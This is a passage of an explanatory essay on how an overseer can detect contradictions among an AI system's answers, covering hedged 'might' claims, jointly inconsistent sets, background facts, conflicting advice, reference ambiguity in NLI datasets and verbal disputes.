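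Khoo tested only one hedged story, but people were much more willing to reject the hedge than to call it false. Annotators told to mark a contradiction only when a text is "definitely false" could therefore leave pairs that conflict in this way unmarked, and a detector trained on their labels would learn to miss them.

### Disagreement in one direction

Dynamic semantics treats the meaning of a sentence as an instruction for changing a body of information. Let s be the set of worlds that the information leaves open, and let s[p] be the result of adding p. In the version that Skeels presents, which goes back to the logician Frank Veltman, the rules are:

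- s[p] keeps the worlds in s where p is true.
- s[not-p] keeps the worlds in s where p is false.
- s[might p] leaves s unchanged if p is true in at least one of its worlds, and otherwise produces the empty set.

An empty set means that no world fits the information. Suppose s contains one rainy world and one dry one. Adding "it might be raining" changes nothing, and adding "it is not raining" then leaves the dry world. In the opposite order, "it is not raining" removes the rainy world, and "it might be raining" then empties the set. The pair is therefore consistent only in the first order. Step 2 of the classical argument ignores order, so the dynamic theory can also avoid the absurd conclusion.

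The theory gives up more of classical logic than Holliday and Mandelkern's does. They object that it abandons the laws of non-contradiction and excluded middle, and they know of no evidence from modal language that either law fails. Skeels accepts that non-contradiction fails and defends the result. If a sentence can change the information listeners use to interpret the next one, repeating its words after "not" may not deny what it first said.

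Sensitivity to order also allows disagreement to be one-sided. Sherlock Holmes believes that Moriarty is not the murderer. Watson is undecided, so he believes that Moriarty might be the murderer and that he might not be. Holmes can tell Watson that he is wrong to think Moriarty might be the murderer. But Watson cannot say that Holmes's belief is wrong, because for all Watson knows, Holmes is right.

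Skeels discusses a proposal under which Holmes disagrees with Watson if adding Watson's belief to Holmes's information leaves no possible worlds. Holmes has ruled out every world where Moriarty is guilty, so adding Watson's belief that Moriarty might be the murderer leaves none. Watson's information includes worlds where Moriarty is guilty and worlds where he is not. Adding Holmes's belief that Moriarty is not the murderer removes only the worlds where he is guilty, so under this proposal Watson does not disagree with Holmes.

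The modal test cannot record this difference because it is symmetric. It either reports a conflict between Holmes and Watson or reports none, and an overseer loses useful information either way. If a system says on Monday that Moriarty might be guilty and on Tuesday that he is not, it may have received new evidence. The opposite order deserves more attention, because the system has either lost information or come to doubt something it had treated as settled.

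Not everyone accepts that disagreement can run in only one direction. Simonelli argues in *Why Must Incompatibility Be Symmetric?* (2024) that incompatibility can serve its basic function in conversation only if it is symmetric. *Dynamic "Might" and Symmetric Disagreement* keeps the dynamic theory but bases disagreement on incoherence. Two claims are incoherent, regardless of their order, when no non-empty body of information would stay unchanged whichever of them was added. For example, information that already includes Moriarty's innocence contains no world where he is guilty, so it cannot also support "he might be the murderer".

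Incoherence is the more useful relation for an overseer comparing two fresh conversations, because the conversations have no meaningful order and the overseer needs to know whether one body of information could support both answers. The order-sensitive relation is better when a system learns as it goes.

Watson may still question Holmes's evidence without denying his conclusion. In an example from Khoo, one person infers that the bank is open today because it was open last Saturday. Another replies, "No, the bank might be open today", since nobody has checked whether it is a national holiday. The second speaker is undecided but can still object to treating the matter as settled. An overseer should care about this kind of objection too, because an overconfident answer can mislead a user even when it is true.

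Language models do not yet judge such distinctions reliably. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably". Most had a fixed preference for "yes" or "no", regardless of whether the inference was valid. A detector that always answered "no" when asked about entailment would miss every conflict between hedged answers. If a system gives numerical probabilities instead of hedges, a checker can compare the numbers directly.

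### Three answers that cannot all be true

The modal test compares claims two at a time, so it can also miss a conflict among perfectly definite answers. Suppose a city has a stone bridge, an iron bridge and a railway bridge. In three separate conversations, an AI system answers:

- A: the stone bridge opened before the iron bridge.
- B: the iron bridge opened before the railway bridge.
- C: the railway bridge opened before the stone bridge.

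Any two of these answers can be true together. A and B are both true if the bridges opened in the order stone, iron, railway, and each of the other pairs is true under some other order. But A and B together entail that the stone bridge opened before the railway bridge, which contradicts C. The modal test compares the answers only two at a time, so it detects no conflict among the three, although at least one of them is wrong.

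Testing whole sets of claims solves this problem, as it does with John's marriages. A set is jointly inconsistent when no possible situation makes all its claims true. In classical logic, this means that whichever claim is left out, the others together entail its negation. If no two bridges opened at the same moment, the overseer can also conclude that at least one of the three answers is right, because all three could be false only if every bridge opened at once.

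The computation needed grows quickly with group size, because a hundred answers form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three. Any fixed limit on group size would also miss some conflicts. For example, ten answers might imply that each of ten bridges is older than the next and that the last is older than the first. All ten can't be true, but any nine are consistent. Claims about order are easier to check. A program can draw an arrow from each bridge to the one that supposedly opened later and look for a loop, which takes little time even with many thousands of answers. Claims about other subjects rarely have such a simple structure.

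Hedges also complicate joint tests. Suppose a lottery has three tickets, and the organisers have drawn one winner but not announced it. "Ticket 1 lost", "ticket 2 lost" and "ticket 3 lost" cannot all be true if one ticket won. But if each answer says only that its ticket might have lost, the three answers are compatible, because nobody outside the organisers knows which ticket won.

A checker could still raise a false alarm here. Classical logic lets it infer that ticket 1 won but might have lost, or ticket 2 won but might have lost, or ticket 3 won but might have lost. Each option has the form "it's raining, but it might not be", so a checker that correctly treats such sentences as contradictory would reject the whole set. Holliday and Mandelkern, who discuss a similar lottery, block the inference by giving up the distributive law, which spreads an "and" across the options of an "or".

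### Conflicts that depend on background facts

Many pairs of answers conflict only given some fact that neither of them mentions. Feinmann's sentences about Tajiff, for instance, sounded contradictory only to people who knew which country it was in. Similarly, neither "the bridge opened in 1931" nor "Mayor Costa opened the bridge during her term" entails the negation of the other, because Costa might have been mayor in 1931. An overseer with a list of the city's mayors can check whether she was, and if she wasn't, the two claims conflict.

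Two claims p and q conflict relative to the relevant background facts K when K and p together entail not-q. In this example, K contains the facts that Costa's only term ran from 1934 to 1938 and that the bridge opened only once.

1. Take any possible situation in which K and p are true. The bridge opened in 1931, three years before Costa's term began.
2. The bridge opened only once, so it did not open during her term.
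3. So q is false, and K and p together entail not-q.

Like the modal test, this one is symmetric in classical logic, so the overseer can start from either p or q. The relativised test in effect treats K as a third claim and checks whether K, p and q are jointly inconsistent. A flag therefore shows that at least one of the three contains an error. If the list of mayors is wrong and Costa took office in 1930, both answers may be true.

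K also has to be consistent with each answer on its own. Suppose K includes a report that builders were still working on the unopened bridge in 1932. Then K and p, the answer about 1931, can't both be true, so together they vacuously entail every claim, as the wrong sum did. As a result, p conflicts with every other answer. Adding background facts therefore lets an ordinary wrong date cause a problem that only impossible claims caused before. If K contained every truth, each false answer would conflict with every other answer.

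The test therefore needs three conditions:

- K and p can both be true.
- K and q can both be true.
- K, p and q cannot all be true.

When K already rules out p, the overseer has evidence against p without comparing it with q. The program should report that p conflicts with K and not mention q.

These conditions can hide a real conflict when K is doubtful. Suppose K includes an unreliable guidebook that dates the bridge's opening to 1933, and the system answered 1931 in one conversation and 1934 in another. K rules out both answers, so the relativised test reports no conflict between them. But they conflict whether or not the guidebook is right, because the bridge opened only once. The program could find this conflict by testing the answers against each part of K separately.

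It would then have to keep K as a list of independently stated facts. If it added inferences from the guidebook's date, such as "either the bridge did not open in 1931 or it did not rain in Lisbon on Monday", it would again report a conflict between the claims about the bridge and the rain.

A longer list of facts exposes more conflicts, but any error on the list can cause false flags. The list is harder to control when the detector is a language model, because the model may use remembered facts without stating them. Two models can also disagree about whether a pair of answers conflicts because they remember different dates. An overseer can ask the detector to list each fact it relied on. Those facts may be easier to check than the answers. For example, a city may have good records of its mayors but none of its bridges.

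## Can two answers conflict when both could be true?

Mira has a job offer, and she most wants to be employed a year from now. She asks two AI assistants whether to accept. Assistant A has data showing that her current employer lays off one in five workers each year and the new company lays off one in twenty. It advises her to accept, because that would raise her chance of being employed from 80 percent to 95 percent. Assistant B has the same data, but also has information that Mira would need a new visa, that she would have to resign before applying, and that the authorities refuse half of such applications. It calculates that accepting would give her only about a 48 percent chance, so it advises her not to accept.

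Mira cannot follow both pieces of advice, but both answers may be true if "you should accept" means that accepting gives her the better chance, given the speaker's information. The modal test would then show no conflict. Answers about taste and morality raise the same difficulty, because their truth may depend on a person's tastes or moral standards.

### The argument from disagreement

A standard argument concludes that such answers cannot both be true.

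1. The two speakers disagree.
2. If two speakers disagree in making their claims, the contents of the claims are incompatible.
3. So the contents of these two claims are incompatible.

The content of a claim is what it says, and two contents are incompatible when they cannot both be true. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe discuss the exclusion inference, which concludes from the fact that two people disagree that their claims have incompatible contents. They show its appeal with two pairs of claims. If Gabe says that 3,677 is a prime number and Amanda says it is not, they disagree. If Kara in Australia says "it's raining here" and Tim in Boston says "it's not raining here", they don't. The obvious explanation is that only Gabe and Amanda have made claims that cannot both be true.

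Philosophers use the argument against theories on which the content of a moral claim varies with the speaker. The simplest such theory holds that people who call an action wrong are reporting their own disapproval of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says that it is permitted. If they are only reporting their attitudes, both can be right, and their apparent moral disagreement is not a real one.

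Premise 2 is false for some disagreements. If one person says "let's get a coffee" and another replies "no, let's get a beer", they disagree, but neither proposal is true or false. If one person says that John ate some of the cookies and another replies, "No, John ate all of the cookies," both statements can be true, because the reply corrects only the suggestion that John left a few. A defender of the argument can answer that these disagreements are about a proposal and a suggestion, which ordinary moral disputes don't involve. Khoo and Knobe find that answer reasonable, so they tested ordinary moral disputes.

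### Must somebody be wrong?

In the first experiment, 248 people read about Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. Someone says Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim replies, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Depending on the version, the person Jim contradicts comes from the participant's own culture, a tribe in the Amazon or another planet. Some participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. The others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No".

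The second experiment, with 521 people, removed the word "No" and asked directly whether the two speakers disagreed. The third, with 299 people, used only extraterrestrials and added a factual dispute in which one says Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. The table gives the mean ratings.

| Experiment | Whom Jim contradicts | At least one must be incorrect | "No" is appropriate (1 and 3), or they disagree (2) |
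|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone from the same culture | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | An extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Someone from the same culture | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 2 | An extraterrestrial | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | An extraterrestrial, about Dylan | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | An extraterrestrial, about Napoleon | 5.2 | 5.6 |

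Participants saw a disagreement in every version, but they were less sure that anyone had to be wrong when the other speaker came from further away. The gap between the two ratings was statistically significant only for extraterrestrials in the first experiment, but for all three kinds of speaker in the larger second experiment. The dispute about Napoleon produced no significant gap, so the presence of an alien does not explain the result. Khoo's story about Fat Tony had shown a similar gap for claims with "might".

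The conclusion that people see disagreement without error sounds stronger than the results behind it. Ratings of 3.7 to 4.2 are close to the midpoint of the scale, and the answers varied widely, so many participants probably did think that somebody had to be wrong. The experiments also compared separate groups, and no participant answered both questions, so they don't show that any one person held both views.

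Participants may also have misunderstood the question. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, revisited an earlier study that asked people why someone might disagree with them about a moral claim. Only about 41 percent of the explanations cited a difference in moral attitudes, while 44 percent cited another cause and the rest were unclear. One participant, asked about firing a gun into a crowd, thought the other person might be imagining an attempt to protect people from a threat. Someone who interprets a disagreement this way can say that both sides are right without thinking that moral truth varies. This is less likely in Khoo and Knobe's study, because both speakers judge the same described act. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2024), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, offer evidence for another explanation, that people use such answers to signal how much they tolerate disagreement.

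Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, is more confident in the method. He accepts that asking whether someone must be wrong is a poor test of belief in objective morality, since a person who thinks each culture fixes its own morality would also say that one of two neighbours who disagree is wrong. But he argues that the question is a decent measure of whether people think both claims can be true, which is all that premise 2 concerns.

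Absolutists, who hold that a moral sentence has the same content whoever says it, can reply that the participants were mistaken about morality. Khoo and Knobe answer that even mistaken people reveal what they take words to mean. Someone ignorant of physics might think that "the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" could be true in one place and false in another. That person is wrong about physics but understands the word "here". Likewise, if the meaning of "wrong" guaranteed that one of the speakers had said something false, people who know English should have noticed. An absolutist can still say that "incorrect" does not quite mean "false", or that the participants' opinions about morality overrode their grasp of the language. Khoo and Knobe concede that their argument is not decisive, but it does mean that anyone who treats premise 2 as obvious needs to defend it.

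### A clash of preferences

If the contents of the two answers are compatible, something else has to explain the disagreement. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, begins with the meaning of "ought". Saying that someone ought to do something means, roughly, that doing it makes some goal more likely than doing anything else would. The speaker usually states neither the goal nor the information used to judge what is likely. In Mira's case, the two assistants have the same goal but different information.

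In Finlay's example, Sadie has kidnapped Angie and forces her to choose one of two six-chambered revolvers and fire it at her own head. The left one holds one round and the right one holds three, so Angie concludes that she ought to use the left. Another captive, Bertie, knows that five people have already fired the left revolver and survived, and that nobody has spun the cylinder since, so the next shot will be fatal. He has time only to whisper that she ought to use the right.

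Both statements are true on Finlay's analysis. Angie's information gives her a five in six chance of surviving with the left revolver, while Bertie's gives her none. Both sets of information give her an even chance with the right. Bertie still seems to disagree with her, and Finlay explains this by pointing to Angie's goal. She wants to survive and does not separately care whether her "ought" sentence is true, so Bertie helps her most by ignoring that sentence and offering one based on better information. Each expresses a preference about which revolver she fires, and she cannot satisfy both. *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay, 2010) had earlier given this explanation for disagreements between a person who is deciding and a better-informed adviser.

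The next part of the story supports the idea that purpose matters. Angie fires the left revolver and, by a fluke, lives. Connie, a detective, visits her in hospital and tells her that she was right, because her choice was the only sensible one given what she knew. Connie has learned everything Bertie knew, but she agrees with Angie because she wants to comfort her and it is too late for advice.

Sadie's disagreement with Angie is harder to explain. As the police lead her away, Sadie can gloat that Angie was wrong and ought to have used the right revolver. But she never wanted Angie to escape unharmed, so she isn't expressing a preference for the right revolver. Finlay's answer is that Sadie conveys a hypothetical preference: she would prefer the right revolver if she shared Angie's goal. This handles the case, but Finlay now needs beliefs, preferences and hypothetical preferences to explain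 what an absolutist explains with incompatible contents alone.

Khoo and Knobe suggest instead that to make a claim is to propose a change to what the people in a conversation jointly accept, and that two claims clash when no coherent state of the conversation would fit both proposals. But Beddor points out in *Subjective Disagreement* that people can disagree without ever speaking to each other. Finlay (2017) raises a similar objection about separate conversations in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, and also argues that most moral disputes are about what to do, even if some are about how to use the word "ought". The objection matters for Mira because her assistants never talk to each other. A preference about what she does can still clash with one from a different conversation.

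### Kinds of disagreement

In the "Disagreement" chapter of *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) distinguishes several kinds of disagreement and asks which of them a given dispute contains. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which disagreements are real.

- **Noncotenability.** One person could not adopt the other's attitude without changing their mind. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance disagrees in this sense with one who gives it 80 percent.
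- **Preclusion of joint satisfaction.** The two attitudes cannot both get what they aim at. Alvin and Melvin both want to eat the only cupcake.
- **Preclusion of joint accuracy.** If one belief is accurate, the other is not. At two o'clock Andy believes "I am eating a sandwich", and at three David believes "nobody was eating a sandwich an hour ago".

A belief is accurate when its content is true in the circumstances that matter for it, such as who holds it and when. MacFarlane deliberately leaves "precludes" undefined, because defining it in terms of what is possible would again make the wrong sum and the weather report count as conflicting when they don't.

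These distinctions let MacFarlane describe disputes about taste. Suppose Yum says that licorice is tasty and Yuk says it is not. Their preferences are noncotenable on any theory, but MacFarlane doubts that this fully explains their disagreement. Answering "I like this" with "No, I don't like it" sounds wrong, but answering "It's tasty" with "No, it's not tasty" sounds fine. Yuk therefore seems to reject what Yum said as well as how Yum feels, which is evidence that their disagreement is not only a clash of preferences.

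On his own theory, relativism about truth, the two claims have incompatible contents, but their truth depends on who is assessing them. Yum and Yuk each judge both claims by their own taste, and each finds only their own claim accurate. No single standpoint makes both claims accurate, which precludes joint accuracy. But each claim is accurate from its own speaker's standpoint, which cannot happen in a dispute about the age of the earth.

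Philosophers often call disputes like Yum and Yuk's faultless disagreements. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel examines whether such disagreements are possible, defining them as cases where one thinker believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. This seems impossible, because one of the two beliefs must be false. MacFarlane replies that "faultless" has several meanings. It can mean well-grounded, and two people can both have well-grounded but contradictory beliefs about the age of the earth if one of them has misleading evidence. It can also mean true, but neither person can call the other's belief true and keep their own. Relativism allows faultless disagreement in a third sense, because Yum and Yuk can both obey a rule that people should assert only what is accurate from their own standpoint.

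In a later reply to critics, MacFarlane (2021, in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*) shows that under the theory, if Yum comes to dislike licorice, she has to take back her old claim that it is tasty. On a theory that judges the claim by the taste she had when she made it, she has nothing to retract.

In *Minimal Disagreement*, Zeman suspects that all these kinds of disagreement share a single basic notion, since the word "disagree" does not seem to have several meanings. If one couple is arguing about food and another about facts, it is natural to say that both couples disagree.

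### Checking Mira's advice

Objectivists say that Mira ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, including facts nobody knows yet, such as whether she would get the visa. On this view, her assistants' answers can't both be true. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, object with a case in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the correct shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuer ought to block neither, even though this is certainly not the best choice given all the facts.

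Simple contextualists say that "ought" refers to the speaker's own information. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that advisers would then talk past the people they advise, as when someone in Miami says "it is warm here" and someone in Anchorage says "it isn't". Björnsson and Finlay consider a more flexible version, in which "ought" refers to the fullest information the person will have before deciding. On this version, A's answer is false if B's advice reaches Mira in time, but may be true if it never reaches her. The table shows what each theory implies when she reads both answers before deciding.

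| Theory | Can both answers be true? | Is there a genuine conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | No | Yes, in content |
| Simple contextualism alone | Yes | No |
| Contextualism with the fullest information available in time | No | Yes, in content |
| Finlay's account | Yes | Yes, in preferences |
| Khoo and Knobe's proposals, with simple contextualism | Yes | Only if the assistants share a conversation |
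| Relativism about truth | Not from any one standpoint | Yes, in accuracy |

A checker that looks only at content must first determine what each answer means. If it fills in the information each answer leaves unstated, it compares "going by the layoff rates, accepting gives Mira the better chance" with "going by the layoff rates and the visa rules, accepting gives her the worse chance". Both can be true, so the checker reports nothing and misses a conflict that could lead to Mira losing her job.

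A checker that takes the words at face value flags "you should accept" and "you should not accept" as a contradiction, but it will also flag some answers that don't conflict. Suppose Mira accepts the offer, fails to get the visa, and later asks both assistants whether she made the right choice. One says yes, judging by what she knew, and the other says no, judging by how things turned out. An assistant could sensibly give either answer, and accepting one gives Mira no reason to reject the other. For advice about a decision still to come, a checker could test whether the user can follow both answers, without settling what "should" means.

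An overseer often knows less than the assistants, which is a problem for a simple form of relativism. Angie's friend Debbie doesn't know how many rounds either revolver holds. Relative to her information, neither revolver is better, so on this view Angie's claim that she ought to use the left one is false. But as Finlay notes, Debbie would say that she didn't know, not that Angie was wrong. MacFarlane allows the relevant information to change with the assessor's question, but his theory then depends on people's purposes, much as Finlay's does.

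When two assistants give opposite advice, the overseer cannot assume, as with the two dates for the bridge, that one of them has said something false. It helps to ask each assistant what information and goal it based its advice on. If A changes its advice after learning about the visa, the conflict came from missing information. If A had assumed that Mira mainly wanted higher pay, more facts might not resolve the conflict, and she would have to say which goal matters more to her. If both assistants have the same information and goal and still give opposite advice, their answers cannot both be true even on Finlay's account, so at least one of them has made a mistake.

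## Are the two answers about the same thing?

Mira's two assistants disagreed about what she should do, but both were discussing the same job offer. An overseer can't always assume that two answers are about the same thing. If an AI system says in one conversation that the bridge opened in 1931 and in another that it opened in 1934, the answers conflict only if both refer to the same bridge and use "opened" in the same sense. One answer might give the year the first train crossed, and the other the year the first car did.

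Reference determinacy is the assumption that two texts refer to the same people, things, events and time. The people who built the main NLI datasets relied on it, and detectors trained on those datasets tend to classify texts as if it were true even when it is false.

### Two boats and a sandwich

Anyone who labels contradictions has to decide whether to assume that both sentences describe the same event, as Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explain in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They compare "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with the same sentence about the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if they may describe different ones.

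Neither policy works for every pair. If we don't assume that two texts describe the same event, ordinary reports of events almost never conflict, because two reports of a sinking could be about different boats. Only sweeping claims would still produce contradictions, as when one text says that no boat has ever sunk in the Pacific and another reports that one did. If we do assume it, we get absurd contradictions. Bowman and colleagues pair a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court with someone's remark that they had a sandwich for lunch. These would count as a contradiction, because no single event can be both a court appointment and a lunch.

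To solve this, they collected sentences for which the assumption is natural. They showed workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false caption. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MNLI in much the same way from ten kinds of written and spoken English. Their workers read a line of text and wrote, among other things, a sentence that was "definitely incorrect about the situation or event in the line".

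Labels made this way can look strange to someone who doesn't know about the shared photo. One SNLI pair is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators called it a contradiction, since a road with a crowd on it isn't lonely. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that without the assumption of a shared photo, the label would probably be neutral, because the sentences most likely describe unrelated events.

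An overseer can treat whether two answers are about the same thing as one more background fact, and assign it a probability. If both answers about the bridge concern the same opening of the same bridge, 1931 and 1934 cannot both be right. The probability that at least one answer is false is therefore at least as high as the probability that both concern the same opening. An overseer who is 70 percent sure that they concern the same opening can be at least 70 percent sure that the system has made a mistake.

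People who judge K for themselves report very few contradictions. In *PROPSEGMENT*, Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues (2022) asked raters to compare statements from one document with a second document on the same topic, such as another news report of the same event. The raters had to judge from the context whether the two documents referred to the same things. Only 0.2 percent of their labels were contradictions, and most of those concerned facts that do not change with time, such as whether an American football team joined its league in 1949 or 1950. Bowman and colleagues predicted this result, but the documents also agreed on most facts, so there may have been few conflicts to find.

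### Detectors that assume too much

A detector that always treats two texts as being about the same subject will flag too many contradictions when the texts come from different sources. To measure this, Chen and colleagues built RefNLI, a benchmark of 1,143 pairs, each with a claim and a Wikipedia sentence. They took the claims from two fact-checking collections, FEVER and VitaminC, and used a keyword search to find ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. RoBERTa, an NLI model, then labelled every sentence in those passages against the claim. The researchers sampled only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled as entailment or contradiction and whose sentence came from a different page than the real evidence, then labelled those pairs themselves.

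| Label | When it applies | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The sentence could not support or contradict the claim, whatever its words refer to | 905 |
| Ambiguous | The texts may or may not share a subject, and the right label depends on it | 135 |
| Contradiction | The texts probably share a subject, and the sentence makes the claim unlikely | 66 |
| Entailment | The texts probably share a subject, and the sentence fully supports the claim | 37 |

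One claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and RoBERTa labeled it as contradicting a sentence about prospective deposits of rare-earth elements. The sentence doesn't name a place, but the correct label is "neutral" wherever the deposits are, because coal is not a rare-earth element. Another claim is that Sabbir Khan debuted as a director in 2001, while the Wikipedia sentence gives 2009 as the year "he" debuted. The two conflict if "he" is Khan, but the sentence alone doesn't show who "he" is, so the correct label is "ambiguous". RoBERTa again chose "contradiction".

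Chen and colleagues then tested other models, which had to choose among the three usual labels. They trained T5, a language model from Google, on five collections of examples, both together and separately. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger general-purpose model, after showing it eight worked examples. The table gives the results for contradictions. The numbers of flags are calculated from the published percentages.

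| Model and training data | Correct flags, out of 66 | All flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all five collections | 61 | 387 | 15.76% | 92.42% |
| T5, SNLI only | 62 | 738 | 8.40% | 93.94% |
| T5, MNLI only | 62 | 568 | 10.91% | 93.94% |
| T5, ANLI only | 60 | 315 | 19.04% | 90.91% |
| T5, VitaminC only | 55 | 280 | 19.64% | 83.33% |
| T5, FEVER only | 9 | 143 | 6.29% | 13.64% |
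| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 39 | 106 | 36.79% | 59.09% |

The T5 model trained on all five collections found nearly every contradiction, but about five in six of its flags were wrong. A model trained on SNLI alone, where both sentences in each pair describe the same photo, flagged contradictions almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues found ANLI the most useful collection to include. Its makers probably enforced reference determinacy the least, but the collections differ in too many other ways to prove that this is why ANLI helped most. Gemini raised far fewer false alarms but missed 27 of the 66 contradictions.

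These error rates don't represent everyday use, because RefNLI contains only pairs that RoBERTa had already labelled as entailment or contradiction. All 905 neutral pairs are therefore RoBERTa's mistakes, and a model with similar training is likely to repeat many of them. The sampling may also make recall look better than it is, because it excluded any contradiction that RoBERTa had labelled neutral. The scores also appear to leave out the 135 ambiguous pairs, since each model's predictions add up to 1,008. An overseer's detector would have to label such pairs too.

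As a remedy, Chen and colleagues removed the training examples that seemed most likely to depend on the assumption. For each entailment or contradiction, they divided the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. They discarded the example if the result was 0.15 or less, and resampled the neutral examples to keep the labels balanced. T5's precision on contradictions rose from 15.76 to 20.29 percent, while recall fell from 92.42 to 84.85 percent. This means 106 fewer false alarms and five more misses.

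The improvement is modest, possibly because shared words show only that two texts have a similar topic, and such texts can still describe different things. The filter discards the pair about the race car and the lonely road, which share only the word "a" out of 17 distinct words. It would keep the two sentences about sinking boats as a contradiction because they share six words out of eight, although they depend on the assumption just as much. It would also keep "the bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge opened in 1934", which could describe two bridges with similar histories.

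### What annotators disagree about

Human annotators also disagree about reference. ChaosNLI contains labels from 100 people for each of several thousand pairs from SNLI, MNLI and another source, and nobody told those annotators to assume a shared subject. Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 of the SNLI and MNLI pairs and found ambiguous references in nearly half. They conclude that this ambiguity explains part of the disagreement, especially between "contradiction" and "neutral", but their correlations don't clearly support that. A correlation of −1 means that annotators separate two labels perfectly. For contradiction and neutral in SNLI, the correlation is −0.61 when the reference is ambiguous and −0.23 when it is clear, so annotators separated these labels better when the reference was ambiguous.

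*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) offers more direct evidence. Jiang and de Marneffe read 510 MNLI pairs, most of them from ChaosNLI, and identified likely reasons why annotators disagreed about each one. Uncertainty about whether the texts refer to the same things was the only reason they gave for about 12 percent of the pairs. In one of these, the first text says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal prime minister, and the second says that her husband did. Of 100 annotators, 31 chose "contradiction", 45 "neutral" and 24 "entailment". The texts conflict if they describe a single term of office, but the two men might have served at different times.

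Gemini 1.0 Ultra dates from 2023, and newer models agree well with people when people agree with each other. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* reports how often 13 recent models chose the most common human label for 1,599 ChaosNLI pairs. The most accurate, Google's Gemma 4 31B, chose it for 75 percent of all pairs, 94 percent of pairs on which at least 80 annotators agreed, and every pair on which at least 90 agreed. But these pairs come from MNLI, whose writers were describing one situation, so a high score doesn't show that a model would notice when two answers are about different bridges.

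### When a word has two meanings

Other pairs in Jiang and de Marneffe's sample turn on the meaning of a word. In one, a speaker complains that a venue isn't large enough and says that about 40,000 people once squeezed into it. The second text says that the venue doesn't hold many people. Annotators can agree on the number and still disagree about whether 40,000 counts as "many", and here three thought the second text followed from the first while two thought it contradicted it.

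Philosophers call this kind of disagreement a verbal dispute. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who argue about whether he goes round it may agree on every movement that the man and the squirrel made.

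Chalmers thinks a dispute can be verbal even when the two sides contradict each other. Suppose both sides intend "go round" in whatever sense their community gives it, and the community uses only one of the two senses. Then one side asserts what the other denies, and one of them is wrong. The dispute is still verbal, because it exists only on account of a disagreement about what a phrase means. The modal test correctly flags this case, since one answer is false. But the mistake is about what "go round" means, so an overseer would be wrong to take the flag as evidence of a mistake about the squirrel.

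People often cannot define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that does not need definitions. He calls it the method of elimination.

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the two sides still disagree about, where the disagreement is part of the original dispute and is not itself verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there is none, it is probably wholly verbal.

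Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first, either way, would lead reasonable people to settle the second. For example, if two people dispute whether Pluto is a planet and then stop using the word "planet", it may be hard to find anything they still disagree about.

To apply the method to the bridge, the overseer asks for both answers again without the word "opened". Suppose the first becomes "trains began to cross the bridge in 1931" and the second becomes "cars began to cross the bridge in 1934". The overseer then asks in each conversation whether the other statement is also true. If the system accepts both statements in both conversations, the original conflict was verbal. If it says in the second conversation that no train crossed before 1934, the conflict is factual and is about when trains began to cross.

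Chalmers describes his method as a heuristic, and it can fail when a language has too few words. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who could not use it might be unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers expects such cases to be rare in English. A verbal dispute may still have serious consequences. If a contract makes a builder's payment due when the bridge "opens", the payment date depends on what that word means.

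Differences in meaning can hide conflicts as well as create them. Suppose the system says in two conversations that the bridge opened in 1931, but in one it means that the first train crossed that year, and in the other that the first car did. The answers match word for word, so a detector won't flag them, even if the system would give two different years for the first car when asked directly. Chalmers calls such cases verbal agreement. An overseer can look for them by asking the system to restate matching answers, at least when the answers are important.

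### Explaining a contradiction away

Even when two statements use their words in the same way, some further fact may allow both to be true. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" seem to conflict until someone adds that Cassie buys it for her colleagues. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), who give this example, tested how well language models can invent such explanations.

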